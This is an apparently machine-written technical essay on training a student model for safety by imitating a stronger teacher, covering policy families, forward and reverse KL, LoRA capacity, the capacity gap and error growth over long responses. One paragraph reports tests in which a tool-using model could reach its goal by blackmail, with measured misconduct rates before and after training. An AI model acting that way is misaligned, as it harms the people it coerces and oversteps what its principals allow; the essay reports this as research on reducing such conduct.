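# Representational limits and data limits in training a model for safety on a stronger teacher's demonstrations

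## What a student can and cannot learn from a teacher's demonstrations

Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a language model by imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes responses to a set of prompts, and developers then further train a second model, the student, until it gives similar responses. This is a form of distillation, which developers mostly use to pass a large model's abilities on to a small one that is cheaper to run. They also use it for safety. The teacher demonstrates how to decline to help with a crime, admit ignorance, or behave when given access to someone's files, and the student copies it.

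A student has a fixed number of adjustable weights, and each setting of them amounts to one way of responding to prompts. Training picks one of these settings, so adding more demonstrations cannot teach the student behaviour that none of them produces. Demonstrations can still move the student to a setting that its own trial and error would not find, or to a close substitute for the teacher's behaviour when it cannot copy that behaviour exactly. How much safety this can provide is a separate and harder question.

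### Safety training by example

Refusals are the simplest case. A developer adds harmful prompts, each paired with a safe refusal, to an ordinary set of instructions and answers, then trains a model on the combined set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, cites a finding by Bianchi and colleagues that making refusals about 5% of the training set is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

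A teacher model can write the refusals instead of people. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), the student is Llama-3-8B, which has had only general training on text, and the teacher is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also trained to follow instructions. The teacher's responses explain the harm and suggest something better, so they vary much more than stock refusals. The researchers removed empty and malformed responses and checked samples from each category of harm rather than assuming the responses were safe. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a common variant in which a larger teacher writes candidate responses and a separate classifier discards the unsafe ones. The student then imitates only the remaining responses, which may be safer than the teacher's usual behavior.

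A "stronger" teacher here means one that is better at the behaviour being taught, even if it is less capable overall. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher with 1.7 billion weights, whose training had included safety material from the start, to train students of the same size and larger. On three tests of general ability, this teacher averaged 27.42%, while a student of the same size averaged 48.20% after learning from it.

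Honesty is harder to demonstrate. A capable teacher can sound confident because it knows the answer, but a student that copies the tone without the knowledge becomes less honest. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from an AI company that offers fine-tuning tools, lists this as a known problem with training on teacher-written text.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which a model with tools and a strong goal could reach that goal unethically, for example through blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take such opportunities reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training the same model on transcripts in which the assistant was also more likely to reason about the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%. The model's weights could therefore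 be set to do better than 15%, but training on the first set of demonstrations did not find such a setting.

### Policies and policy families

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. For example, we can sort the possible responses to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wireless network into three kinds: a bare refusal, a refusal that offers a lawful alternative, and compliance. A teacher's policy on this prompt might be (0.5, 0.499, 0.001), so it complies once in a thousand times.

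The student's policy family, Π, is the set of policies the student can express by some setting of its trainable weights. A real language model's family is enormous, but suppose for this example that Π has only two members, a "blend" at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and a "refuser" at (0.98, 0.019, 0.001). *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) calls a case realizable if the teacher's policy belongs to Π and misspecified if it does not. This example is misspecified because the teacher's policy is neither the blend nor the refuser. The best-in-family policy is the member of Π that scores highest on the standard that matters. If the standard is the share of safe responses, that member is the refuser, which complies no more often than the teacher.

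Llama-3-8B and its Instruct version share an architecture, so when all the weights can be trained, the student could reach the teacher's exact weights, and the case is realizable by construction. Zhang and colleagues built cases like this by improving a base model at number puzzles or mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and then using the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's score. They also trained a student with 3 billion weights on solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that scores over 95% on a standard set of school problems, but that student scored well below its teacher.

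This fits the view that the family was the obstacle but does not prove it. Zhang and colleagues infer misspecification from the difference between the two models, and nobody has ruled out that some setting of the smaller model's weights scores 95%.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) takes plainer examples from robotics. A human driver may recognise a hand gesture at a junction that a self-driving car's perception system cannot pick out, and more recordings of human driving would not improve the car's sensors. A humanoid robot may be unable to jump high enough to dunk a basketball as a person does, but it could still learn a layup, which is the sort of close substitute that a restricted student should aim for.

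### Two ways to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to raise the probability of fixed, teacher-written responses. A model writes a response as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, SFT lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student's policy and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the teacher's refusal opens with a token to which the student gives probability 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 brings its share down to about 0.1.

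In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point, and training uses these probabilities to correct the student token by token. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a small student that treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, overlooking that ice melts. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Shang and colleagues prefer this method for safety because it corrects the student in situations the teacher would rarely reach. It can correct a student mid-sentence after it has begun to comply with a harmful request, whereas a teacher that refuses from its first word never demonstrates how to stop partway.

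The two methods usually measure mismatch differently as well. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the teacher's policy $\pi_T$ with the student's, and it has two directions:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_y \pi_T(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_y \pi_S(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_S(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}.$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student's and teacher's policies agree. Forward KL weights each response by how often the teacher gives it, so it penalises the student for missing responses the teacher gives. Reverse KL weights each response by how often the student gives it, so it penalises the student for giving responses the teacher would not. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that matching a teacher's probabilities with the usual loss is equivalent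 to minimising forward KL, because the two differ only by a constant. SFT on sampled responses has the same target, while on-policy distillation commonly minimises reverse KL.

In the wireless example, the direction of the KL divergence determines which student training produces. The forward KL is 0.22 for the blend and 1.29 for the refuser, because the refuser almost never offers the lawful alternative that makes up half of the teacher's responses. SFT therefore produces the blend, which complies one time in five. The reverse KL is 0.88 for the blend and 0.60 for the refuser, so on-policy distillation produces the refuser. *PolicyAlign* (2026) recommends reverse KL for safety on the grounds that keeping probability off unsafe responses matters more than covering every response the teacher might give. In the example, however, this student has lost the more helpful kind of refusal.

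Thinking Machines Lab notes that SFT, which minimizes forward KL, can add tokens the student would otherwise never have produced, while reverse-KL methods work within what the starting model already writes. Song and Zheng explain this limit for the version of reverse KL that scores only the sampled token. A low score makes a bad token less likely but doesn't identify a better one, and an alternative that the student rarely samples gets little direct training signal.

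### Three nested sets

Whether a policy is available to a student depends on what we hold fixed. The largest set contains every policy that the student's architecture can express with any weights. Π is the subset that the student can express by changing only the weights the developer chooses to train. The reachable policies are the members of Π that a given training method finds from a given starting model.

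The first two sets coincide if the developer trains every weight. Many developers instead train an adapter, usually LoRA. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a product $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is called the rank. If the rank is low, Π may well exclude a teacher that full fine-tuning would include. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could be such a teacher for a small adapter on Llama-3-8B.

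*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) worked out the rank at which an adapted model can match a target model exactly. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, asks how close an adapter can come below full rank, for one attention head (a component that weights earlier tokens by their relevance). If $p_*$ is the target's attention on an input $u$ and $p_M$ is the attention after an update $M$, the quantity to bound is

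$$\mathcal{E}_r = \inf_{\operatorname{rank}(M) \le r} \; \mathbb{E}_u \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_*(\cdot \mid u) \,\|\, p_M(\cdot \mid u)\big),$$

the smallest average error that any update of rank $r$ achieves. The number of training examples appears nowhere in it, so a lower bound on $\mathcal{E}_r$ is an error that no quantity of data removes. Parts of the target update that the task's inputs never activate cost nothing to leave out. An adapter can thus be too small to copy a teacher in general and large enough to copy it on the prompts at hand, which is of limited comfort in safety work, where an attacker chooses some of the prompts later. The bounds are also loose. For one illustrative choice of constants the upper one is some 20,000 times the lower, and they cover attention inside a head, which does not by itself fix the model's response.

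Storage capacity is unlikely to be the problem. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter for a model of 7 billion weights, which has about 40 million trainable weights, can hold about 80 million bits. One of the safety datasets that Kutasov and colleagues used had 3 million tokens. The adapter could store nearly 27 bits for each of them, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 100,000. It could therefore memorize the entire dataset, although that wouldn't guarantee good responses to new prompts. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters perform like full fine-tuning in most settings where developers adapt an already trained model.

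It is harder to tell whether a policy lies outside Π or training merely failed to reach it. Conangla Planes points out that comparing adapters of several ranks shows which rank worked, but not whether a smaller adapter lacked capacity or was just harder to train. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments on competition mathematics, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after SFT but by only 6% after on-policy distillation. Because the rank was the same, this suggests that part of the 13% gap came from how the adapter was trained, not from its capacity.

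Demonstrations change the reachable set, which contains the policies in Π that the student can reach through training. *ThinkSafe* notes that a student's own samples may contain few acceptable refusals of harmful requests. A method that rewards the student's good responses then has little to reward. Training on a teacher's refusals can move the student to policies that refuse often, which it could already represent before it saw any demonstrations.

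### Enlarging the family

To get beyond Π, a developer has to change something other than the number of demonstrations. The developer can train more weights, by raising the adapter's rank or fine-tuning without an adapter, which widens Π towards everything the architecture allows. Using a larger student widens what the architecture allows, and may also reduce the capacity gap, in which strengthening the teacher beyond some point produces a worse student.

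Letting a model write out its reasoning enlarges the family of functions it can compute without adding weights. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Without one, a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has only a fixed depth of computation in which to reach an answer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that such a model, at constant numerical precision, can compute only functions in a class named AC⁰, which excludes some simple serial tasks, such as tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. With $T$ intermediate steps, the same kind of transformer can express any function that a circuit of size $T$ computes, provided that its internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's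 length, however, the model stays within AC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, and hence any computer program.

This would matter for safety when, for example, an assistant must trace a long chain of permissions before deleting a file. If the developer allows only an immediate yes or no, the correct verdicts in the demonstrations may come from a function the student cannot represent. Where the theorems show that a student can represent a function, they prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

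Tools can also enlarge the family of functions a model can compute. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that they strictly extend what a model can do within a fixed token budget, since one call can replace a computation too long to write out. The kind of tool matters, at least for the models studied in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026). A tool with finite memory and a limited set of commands adds almost nothing to these models, because a model of the same general type could do the tool's work itself. But giving them a single tape of unlimited length as a tool is enough for any computation.

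### Dividing up the shortfall

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the difference between a teacher's performance and a student's to three kinds of error:

1. Misspecification error arises because the family does not contain the teacher's policy.
2. Finite-sample error arises because the demonstrations are limited in number.
3. Optimisation error arises because the search within the family is imperfect.

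Let $V(\pi)$ be the share of safe responses under a policy $\pi$. Write $\pi_\infty$ for the member of Π that fits unlimited demonstrations best, $\pi_n$ for the member that fits $n$ demonstrations best, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that training delivers. Then

$$V(\pi_T) - V(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{V(\pi_T) - V(\pi_\infty)}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{V(\pi_\infty) - V(\pi_n)}_{\text{finite sample}} + \underbrace{V(\pi_n) - V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

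More demonstrations reduce the finite-sample error, and a better search reduces the optimisation error. But Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write that misspecification error "cannot be improved by a better algorithm or more computation."

A larger Π tends to lower the misspecification error but raise the finite-sample error, since there are more members to tell apart. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) cites a bound for one variant of LoRA in which the excess error grows as $\sqrt{rd/n}$, where $d$ is the width of the weight matrix. Under this bound, doubling the rank requires twice as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. The paper also cites experiments in which raising the rank past a threshold that varied by task worsened performance on new examples.

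The scheme does not fit narrow demonstrations well, because its finite-sample term assumes that demonstrations and tests draw on the same mix of prompts. A million chat transcripts could bring that term close to zero for chat and still barely change how the student behaves when it uses tools. This is a data problem, but more chat transcripts would not fix it.

### A worked example in two dimensions

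Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which every quantity can be computed. A response is a point $(x, y)$ in the plane, and it is safe if $y \ge 0$. A policy is a Gaussian distribution over responses with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so policies differ only in their centres. The teacher's centre is $(-2, 2)$, so its responses are safe with probability $\Phi(2) \approx 0.977$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

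For two such clouds, forward and reverse KL both equal half the squared distance between the centres. SFT and on-policy distillation therefore have the same best fit here, which is the member of the family whose centre is nearest to the teacher's.

In the first family, $x$ is fixed at 0 and $y$ is free, so the centres are the points $(0, m)$. The centre nearest to the teacher is $(0, 2)$. The student centred there never matches the teacher's $x$, but this doesn't make it less safe because safety depends only on $y$. It scores 0.977.

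The second family is restricted to $x = y$, so its centres are the points $(m, m)$. The squared distance to the teacher is $(m+2)^2 + (m-2)^2 = 2m^2 + 8$, which is smallest at $m = 0$. The fitted centre is therefore $(0, 0)$, where half of all responses are unsafe.

The number of demonstrations, $n$, affects how much the fitted $m$ varies between training sets. In the first family, SFT sets $m$ to the average $y$ of the demonstrations, which has mean 2 and variance $1/n$. A new response adds its own variance of 1, so the chance that it is safe, averaged over possible training sets, is $\Phi\big(2/\sqrt{1 + 1/n}\big)$. In the second family, SFT sets $m$ to the average of all the $x$ and $y$ values, which has mean 0 and variance $1/(2n)$.

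| Demonstrations | First family, average safety | Second family, average safety | Second family, typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 0.977 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The typical range spans one standard deviation of the fitted centre on either side.) In the first family, 25 demonstrations bring the student within about 0.002 of the limit, so more data would barely help. In the second, more data only makes the student more reliably bad. A lucky draw of five examples can put it at 0.62, but a hundred bring it back towards 0.5.

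Optimisation error can also lower the first student's score. If the student starts at $(0, 0)$ with unlimited demonstrations, and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, then after five steps the centre has reached only $y = 0.82$ and the student scores 0.79. After thirty steps it scores 0.97. Someone who saw only the 0.79 could easily mistake unfinished training for a shortage of data or capacity.

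The second family contains safe policies. The centre $(2, 2)$ scores 0.977, the same as the teacher, and points further up the line score higher. But $(2, 2)$ is 4 units from the teacher and $(0, 0)$ is 2.8, so a student trained to resemble the teacher ends up at $(0, 0)$ instead. Copying cannot reduce the resulting loss of 0.477, but a method that scored each response directly on safety would move the same student, with the same weights, up the line.

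## The case that the student's capacity is the limit

In the toy example, the student restricted to $x = y$ fell short of its teacher no matter how many demonstrations it had. The argument for capacity as the limit is that real students are often in the same position. The teacher behaves in ways that no setting of the student's weights can reproduce, and the student's closest possible imitation is poor. That would explain the capacity gap, since a stronger teacher's policy could lie further outside Π.

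### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Researchers first saw a stronger teacher produce a weaker student in image classifiers. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained a small network, ResNet18, to match the probabilities of other networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. As the teacher grew from another ResNet18 to ResNet34 and ResNet50, its error rate fell from 30.24% to 26.70% to 23.85%, but the student's rose from 30.57% to 30.79% to 30.95%.

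There were two possible reasons. The student might match the larger teachers well and gain nothing from it, or it might fail to match them. Cho and Hariharan measured the mismatch, found that it was greatest for the largest teachers, and concluded that the large teacher's solution is "not in the solution space of the small student." Their remedy was to stop the teacher's own training early, on the theory that a large network with little training behaves like a small one. A ResNet50 stopped after 35 passes through the data had an error rate of 27.01%, about three points worse than with full training, but its student improved from 29.35% to 29.05%. (In both runs the student also stopped imitating partway through its training, which helped with every teacher.)

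Their ImageNet measurements support this conclusion better than their CIFAR10 ones. On CIFAR10, a set of small images, one student disagreed with its teacher on 1.70% of training images when the teacher was three times as wide as the student, and on 1.69% when it was eight times as wide. On new images the disagreement rose from 6.32% to 7.01%. A student whose weights cannot express the teacher's policy should do poorly on the training images too, so this looks more like poor generalisation than a lack of capacity. On ImageNet, the disagreement on training images did rise with the size of the teacher.

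*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) also identified the gap between the two networks as the problem. It added a medium-sized "assistant" network that learned from the teacher and then taught the student. *A Survey on Recent Teacher-student Learning Studies* (2023) reports that, in this experiment, a two-layer student did not reliably gain from deeper teachers of four to ten layers, but did significantly better with an assistant than without one. Cho and Hariharan found that intermediate steps did not help. Their small network had an error rate of 7.98% when it learned directly from a large network and 8.04% when a medium one was used in between.

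The pattern was different with chatbots. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained on ChatGPT's responses. Training on more of these responses made the students' style more like ChatGPT's, but broad imitation did not improve their scores on a test of factual questions and sometimes lowered them. The students did pick up ChatGPT's safety habits, and their text was significantly less toxic than that of the baseline models. A student too weak to copy a teacher's knowledge may therefore still copy how it refuses.

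### A fitted law for the capacity gap

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the capacity gap in language models on a much larger scale. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Each student learned only to match its teacher's probabilities for the next token. They measured performance by average cross-entropy on unseen text, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the true next tokens.

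They ran three sets of experiments:

- Six teachers, of 198 million to 7.75 billion weights, each taught students that traded size against training tokens at four levels of total computation.
- Four fixed students each learned from teachers that varied in size and length of training.
- Ten teachers taught students of five sizes, each on at least four different amounts of data.

The capacity gap showed up in the third set. As the teacher improved, the student improved with it up to a point and then got worse. The law they fitted to all the runs is

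$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's cross-entropy and $L_T$ is the teacher's. Everything after the plus sign is the loss added by imitation. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets more weights, $N_S$, or more distillation tokens, $D_S$. The factor $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher improves, which makes better teachers harder to imitate.

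The middle bracket compares the teacher with $\tilde L_S$, the cross-entropy the same student would reach if trained on the same amount of text without a teacher. When the teacher is weaker than that student, the bracket is small and reduces the loss added by imitation. Once $L_T$ falls well below $d_1 \tilde L_S$, the bracket is close to 1 and no longer reduces that loss. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the runs, and the formula matched the measurements to within about 1%.

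Improving the teacher lowers the first term and, once the teacher is strong enough, raises the second. As an invented example, if $c_0$ is 2, the middle bracket is 1 and the last bracket is 4, then $L_S = L_T + 4/L_T^2$. A teacher at 2.5 gives a student at 3.14. Improving the teacher to 2.0 improves the student to 3.00, but improving it further to 1.5 worsens the student to 3.28. If the last bracket is 2 instead of 4, the teacher at 1.5 gives a student at 2.39, which is better than the 2.50 from the teacher at 2.0.

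That bracket falls when the student has more weights or has seen more tokens. A capacity gap in an experiment with a fixed budget therefore does not prove that the policy family is too small, since a longer run might have moved the turning point. With unlimited tokens, the bracket falls only to $(A/N_S^{\alpha'})^{\gamma'}$, which depends on the student's size alone. This remainder is the part of the law that supports the case for capacity.

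Busbridge and colleagues interpret the gap as one in learning capacity, by which they mean "both hypothesis space and ability to optimize". Hypothesis space is another name for the policy family. They point out that the teacher's size and training length affected the student only through $L_T$. A small teacher with long training and a large teacher with short training produced equally good students if their cross-entropies matched. A difference in size is therefore only one way for the gap to arise. They also found that the KL divergence between teacher and student always rose as the teacher improved. We would expect this if the student's family no longer contained the teacher's policy, but also if it did and the policy were just harder to find in training.

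The law is limited evidence about safety training because it describes students trained from scratch on web text using all of the teacher's probabilities, whereas SFT trains an already trained model on a small number of written responses. The law also can't account for the students in the experiments that beat their teachers, because its added term is always positive.

### Small students and long reasoning

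Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar gap with SFT. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five tests. One comparison was between long solutions, in which the teacher reflects and revises, and short ones. Another was between solutions from a teacher with 72 billion weights and one with 3 billion. The results for the Qwen2.5 students were:

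| Student's weights | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long solutions hurt students of up to 3 billion weights and helped larger ones. The stronger teacher hurt only the two smallest students. Llama students showed the same pattern, and long solutions began to help them somewhere between 3 and 8 billion weights. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a little long reasoning.

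Li and colleagues attribute this to the students' limited capacity, but some of their results suggest that the policy family was not the obstacle. Base models had a larger gap than the Instruct models made from them, although both can represent the same policies. A 1.5-billion-weight model specialised for mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size. The gap therefore depended on the student's earlier training, and Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the subject knowledge needed to learn from a strong teacher.

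The same student, with 3 billion weights, averaged 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 40.3 when trained on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones alone. Some setting of its weights therefore scores at least 5.6 points higher than the one it reached by training on long solutions alone.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) measures a solution's difficulty by how unlikely it is under the student model, instead of by its length. Two strong teachers answered each of about 12,000 mathematics problems. The researchers then trained students on either the answers that were most likely under the student before training or those that were least likely. After one pass through the data, students of nearly every size did better with likely answers. After five passes, the student with 1.5 billion weights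 still did better with likely answers, scoring 57.6% on one standard mathematics test against 44.4% with unlikely ones. The student with 8 billion weights now did better with unlikely answers on nine of ten tests.

Training did not bring the smallest student closer to its teacher under either choice. A teacher model gave the student's answers no higher probability after training than before, and gave them a lower probability with the likely answers. In one example, this student repeated the question and then the same wrong number over and over, while the 7-billion-weight student finished the problem. This is fairly direct evidence that some students cannot follow a teacher, but the students differed in more than size. The smallest was a general Qwen2.5 model, the 7-billion-weight model had specialised in mathematics, and the 8-billion-weight model belonged to the newer Qwen3 series.

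### Which part of the teacher can transfer

Dang and colleagues explain their results with a geometric model of a teacher and student that each give a yes-or-no answer. Both are linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and answer yes if the total is at least zero. The teacher's weights are $w_*$, and the student starts at $w_0$. A high-capacity student, which can use any weights, ends up at

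$$\hat w = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0).$$

The term $w_* - w_0$ is everything that separates the student from the teacher. $P_X$ projects it onto the directions that occur in the training data, so the student learns only what the demonstrations reveal. A low-capacity student can use only weights in some smaller subspace $F$. It ends up at

$$\hat w = w_0 + P_{X_F}(w_* - w_0),$$

where $X_F$ is the projection of the data's directions onto $F$. Whatever the teacher knows outside $F$ is lost, however often the demonstrations reveal it.

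For example, suppose a teacher flags harmful requests by three features: open threats, coded language, and harm that emerges only over several messages. Its weights on them are $(3, 2, 1)$, and the student's start at $(0, 0, 0)$. Each prompt in the demonstrations contains either an open threat or coded language, and none is a conversation of several messages. The student cannot detect coded language. It ends up at $(3, 0, 0)$, missing the second feature for lack of capacity and the third for lack of data. Adding demonstrations of longer conversations would bring it to $(3, 0, 1)$. A larger student trained on the original demonstrations would reach $(3, 2, 0)$. Matching the teacher's $(3, 2, 1)$ takes both a larger student and the added demonstrations.

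The projection is exact in this example because the features occur separately. If threats and coded language always occurred together, the student would fit the teacher's labels best by giving threats a weight of 5. That would make up for the missing feature on those prompts, but the student would overreact to plain threats elsewhere. The model also assumes that a small student occupies a subspace, so it describes what would follow from a capacity limit but can't establish whether the 1.5-billion-weight student had one.

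### Errors that grow with the length of the response

A small misspecification could matter more than it seems to, because a language model builds a response out of many tokens. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that under misspecification the error from training on next tokens can grow with the response's length, $H$. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance,

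$$D^2(\pi_T, \pi_S) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{\pi_T(y)} - \sqrt{\pi_S(y)}\right)^2,$$

averaged over prompts. It is 0 when two policies agree and 2 when they never give the same response. There are families whose best member has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but in which SFT, even with unlimited demonstrations and perfect optimisation, delivers a policy with an error of the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$ (until this reaches 1).

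If the best member's squared error is 0.0001 and responses are 1,000 tokens long, the trained student's squared error is on the order of $0.0001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.1$. The square root of this error bounds how far a model's share of safe responses can fall below the teacher's. The bound is 1 percentage point for the best member and about 32 points for the trained student. The student's actual drop may be smaller, but a bound this loose is of little use as a safety guarantee.

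A family of two policies is enough to produce the effect. Suppose that on one prompt in 20,000 the teacher always writes the same 1,000-token response. On all other prompts, at each of 1,000 steps, it chooses between two equally good words, each with probability 0.5.

- Policy A copies the teacher perfectly on ordinary prompts, but on the rare prompt it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 0.0067.
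- Policy B copies the teacher perfectly on the rare prompt, but on ordinary prompts it chooses the first word with probability 0.51.

Policy A is entirely wrong on one prompt in 20,000 and right on the rest, so its squared Hellinger error is 0.0001. Policy B is slightly biased on each of 1,000 tokens, and these biases add up to an error of 0.098. SFT still produces B, because it minimizes forward KL, which is lower for B. A's loss is $-\log 0.0067 \approx 5$ on each of the 1,000 tokens it misses, so its forward KL is $1{,}000 \times 5 / 20{,}000 = 0.25$. B's is about 0.0002 per token, or 0.20 in total.

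Rohatgi and colleagues then show that the demonstrations contain enough information for a better method to avoid all of this growth. The ρ-estimator always finds a policy whose error is within a constant factor of that of the best policy in the family, plus a term that disappears with more data, however long the responses are. But it requires solving a min-max problem over the family, which makes it impractical for models of any size.

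Computationally practical methods do worse. The ordinary SFT loss can be off by an unbounded factor if some policies in the family give a response almost no probability. Combining a smoothed loss, which requires the teacher's probabilities, with a new form of cross-validation limits the factor to roughly $H$. No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do better in general, including online imitation learning, in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts.

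Other kinds of efficient algorithm can improve on $H$ only to a limited extent. Rohatgi and colleagues studied autoregressive linear models, in which the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for these models can keep the factor constant, or even limit its growth to a power of $\log H$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, more computation can reduce the factor to $H/K$ for any fixed $K$. With $K = 10$, the error of 0.1 above would be about 0.01.

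These are all worst cases. The growth disappears when the case is realizable, or when some policy in the family is close to the teacher in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that penalizes any response the teacher gives but the student almost never would. Policy A is far from the teacher by this measure because of the rare prompt.

### The same errors measured in KL divergence

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that the growth comes from the choice of Hellinger distance. SFT minimises the forward KL over whole responses, which the paper calls joint KL, so the paper uses joint KL to measure both the trained student and the best member of the family. By that measure, Policy B is the best member, so SFT made no mistake in the example.

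Their bound, for a model that uses the same weights at every token, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \| \hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (1+\eta)\,\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \| \pi) \;+\; \frac{(1+\eta)^2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{(HG+1)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The first term is the misspecification error. Its factor, $1+\eta$, can be as close to 1 as we like and does not involve $H$. The second term is the finite-sample error with $n$ demonstrations. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the family, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $G$ limits how far the teacher's log-probability for any single token can exceed the student's. The second term grows with $H$, and Xu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid that growth.

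| Measure | Factor on the best member's error | Finite-sample error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | grows as $H$ | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ |
| Joint KL | constant | $H \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ |

In the Hellinger analysis, long responses multiply the misspecification error, which no number of demonstrations can remove. In the KL analysis, doubling the response length instead roughly doubles the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee. On this view, more demonstrations would solve much of what looked like a capacity problem.

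Capacity still matters in the KL analysis, however, because the KL divergence between two policies is a sum over tokens. The best member's error can therefore grow with length even though the factor multiplying it does not. Policy B's KL divergence is 0.20 at 1,000 tokens and would be 0.40 at 2,000. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.20 could mean a loss of safety of up to about 32 percentage points, the same as before.

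We can't tell from either measure which policy is safer. If the rare prompt asks for help with a weapon and the fixed response is a refusal, Policy B always refuses, as the teacher does, and Policy A almost never does. B's slight preference for one of two equally good words does no harm. SFT's choice of B would then be right for safety, even though B's Hellinger error is nearly a thousand times larger. But if B's bias at each step were towards an unsafe word, it would matter a great deal, because B would have a thousand chances to choose that word.

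### The capacity gap in practical conditions

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, question how much the capacity gap matters, though they do not dispute that it exists. Using Li and colleagues' public code and data, they added the student's score before distillation, which the original comparison lacked. In most cases distillation lowered the student's score, so comparing two teachers in those cases shows only which one lowered it less.

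This also weakens the capacity explanation of those results. A student that scored higher before training has a setting of its weights that scores higher, so limits on what it can represent did not cause the lower score. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but the possibilities they list include forgetting, a mismatch in style, and teacher solutions that were worse than the student's original training data.

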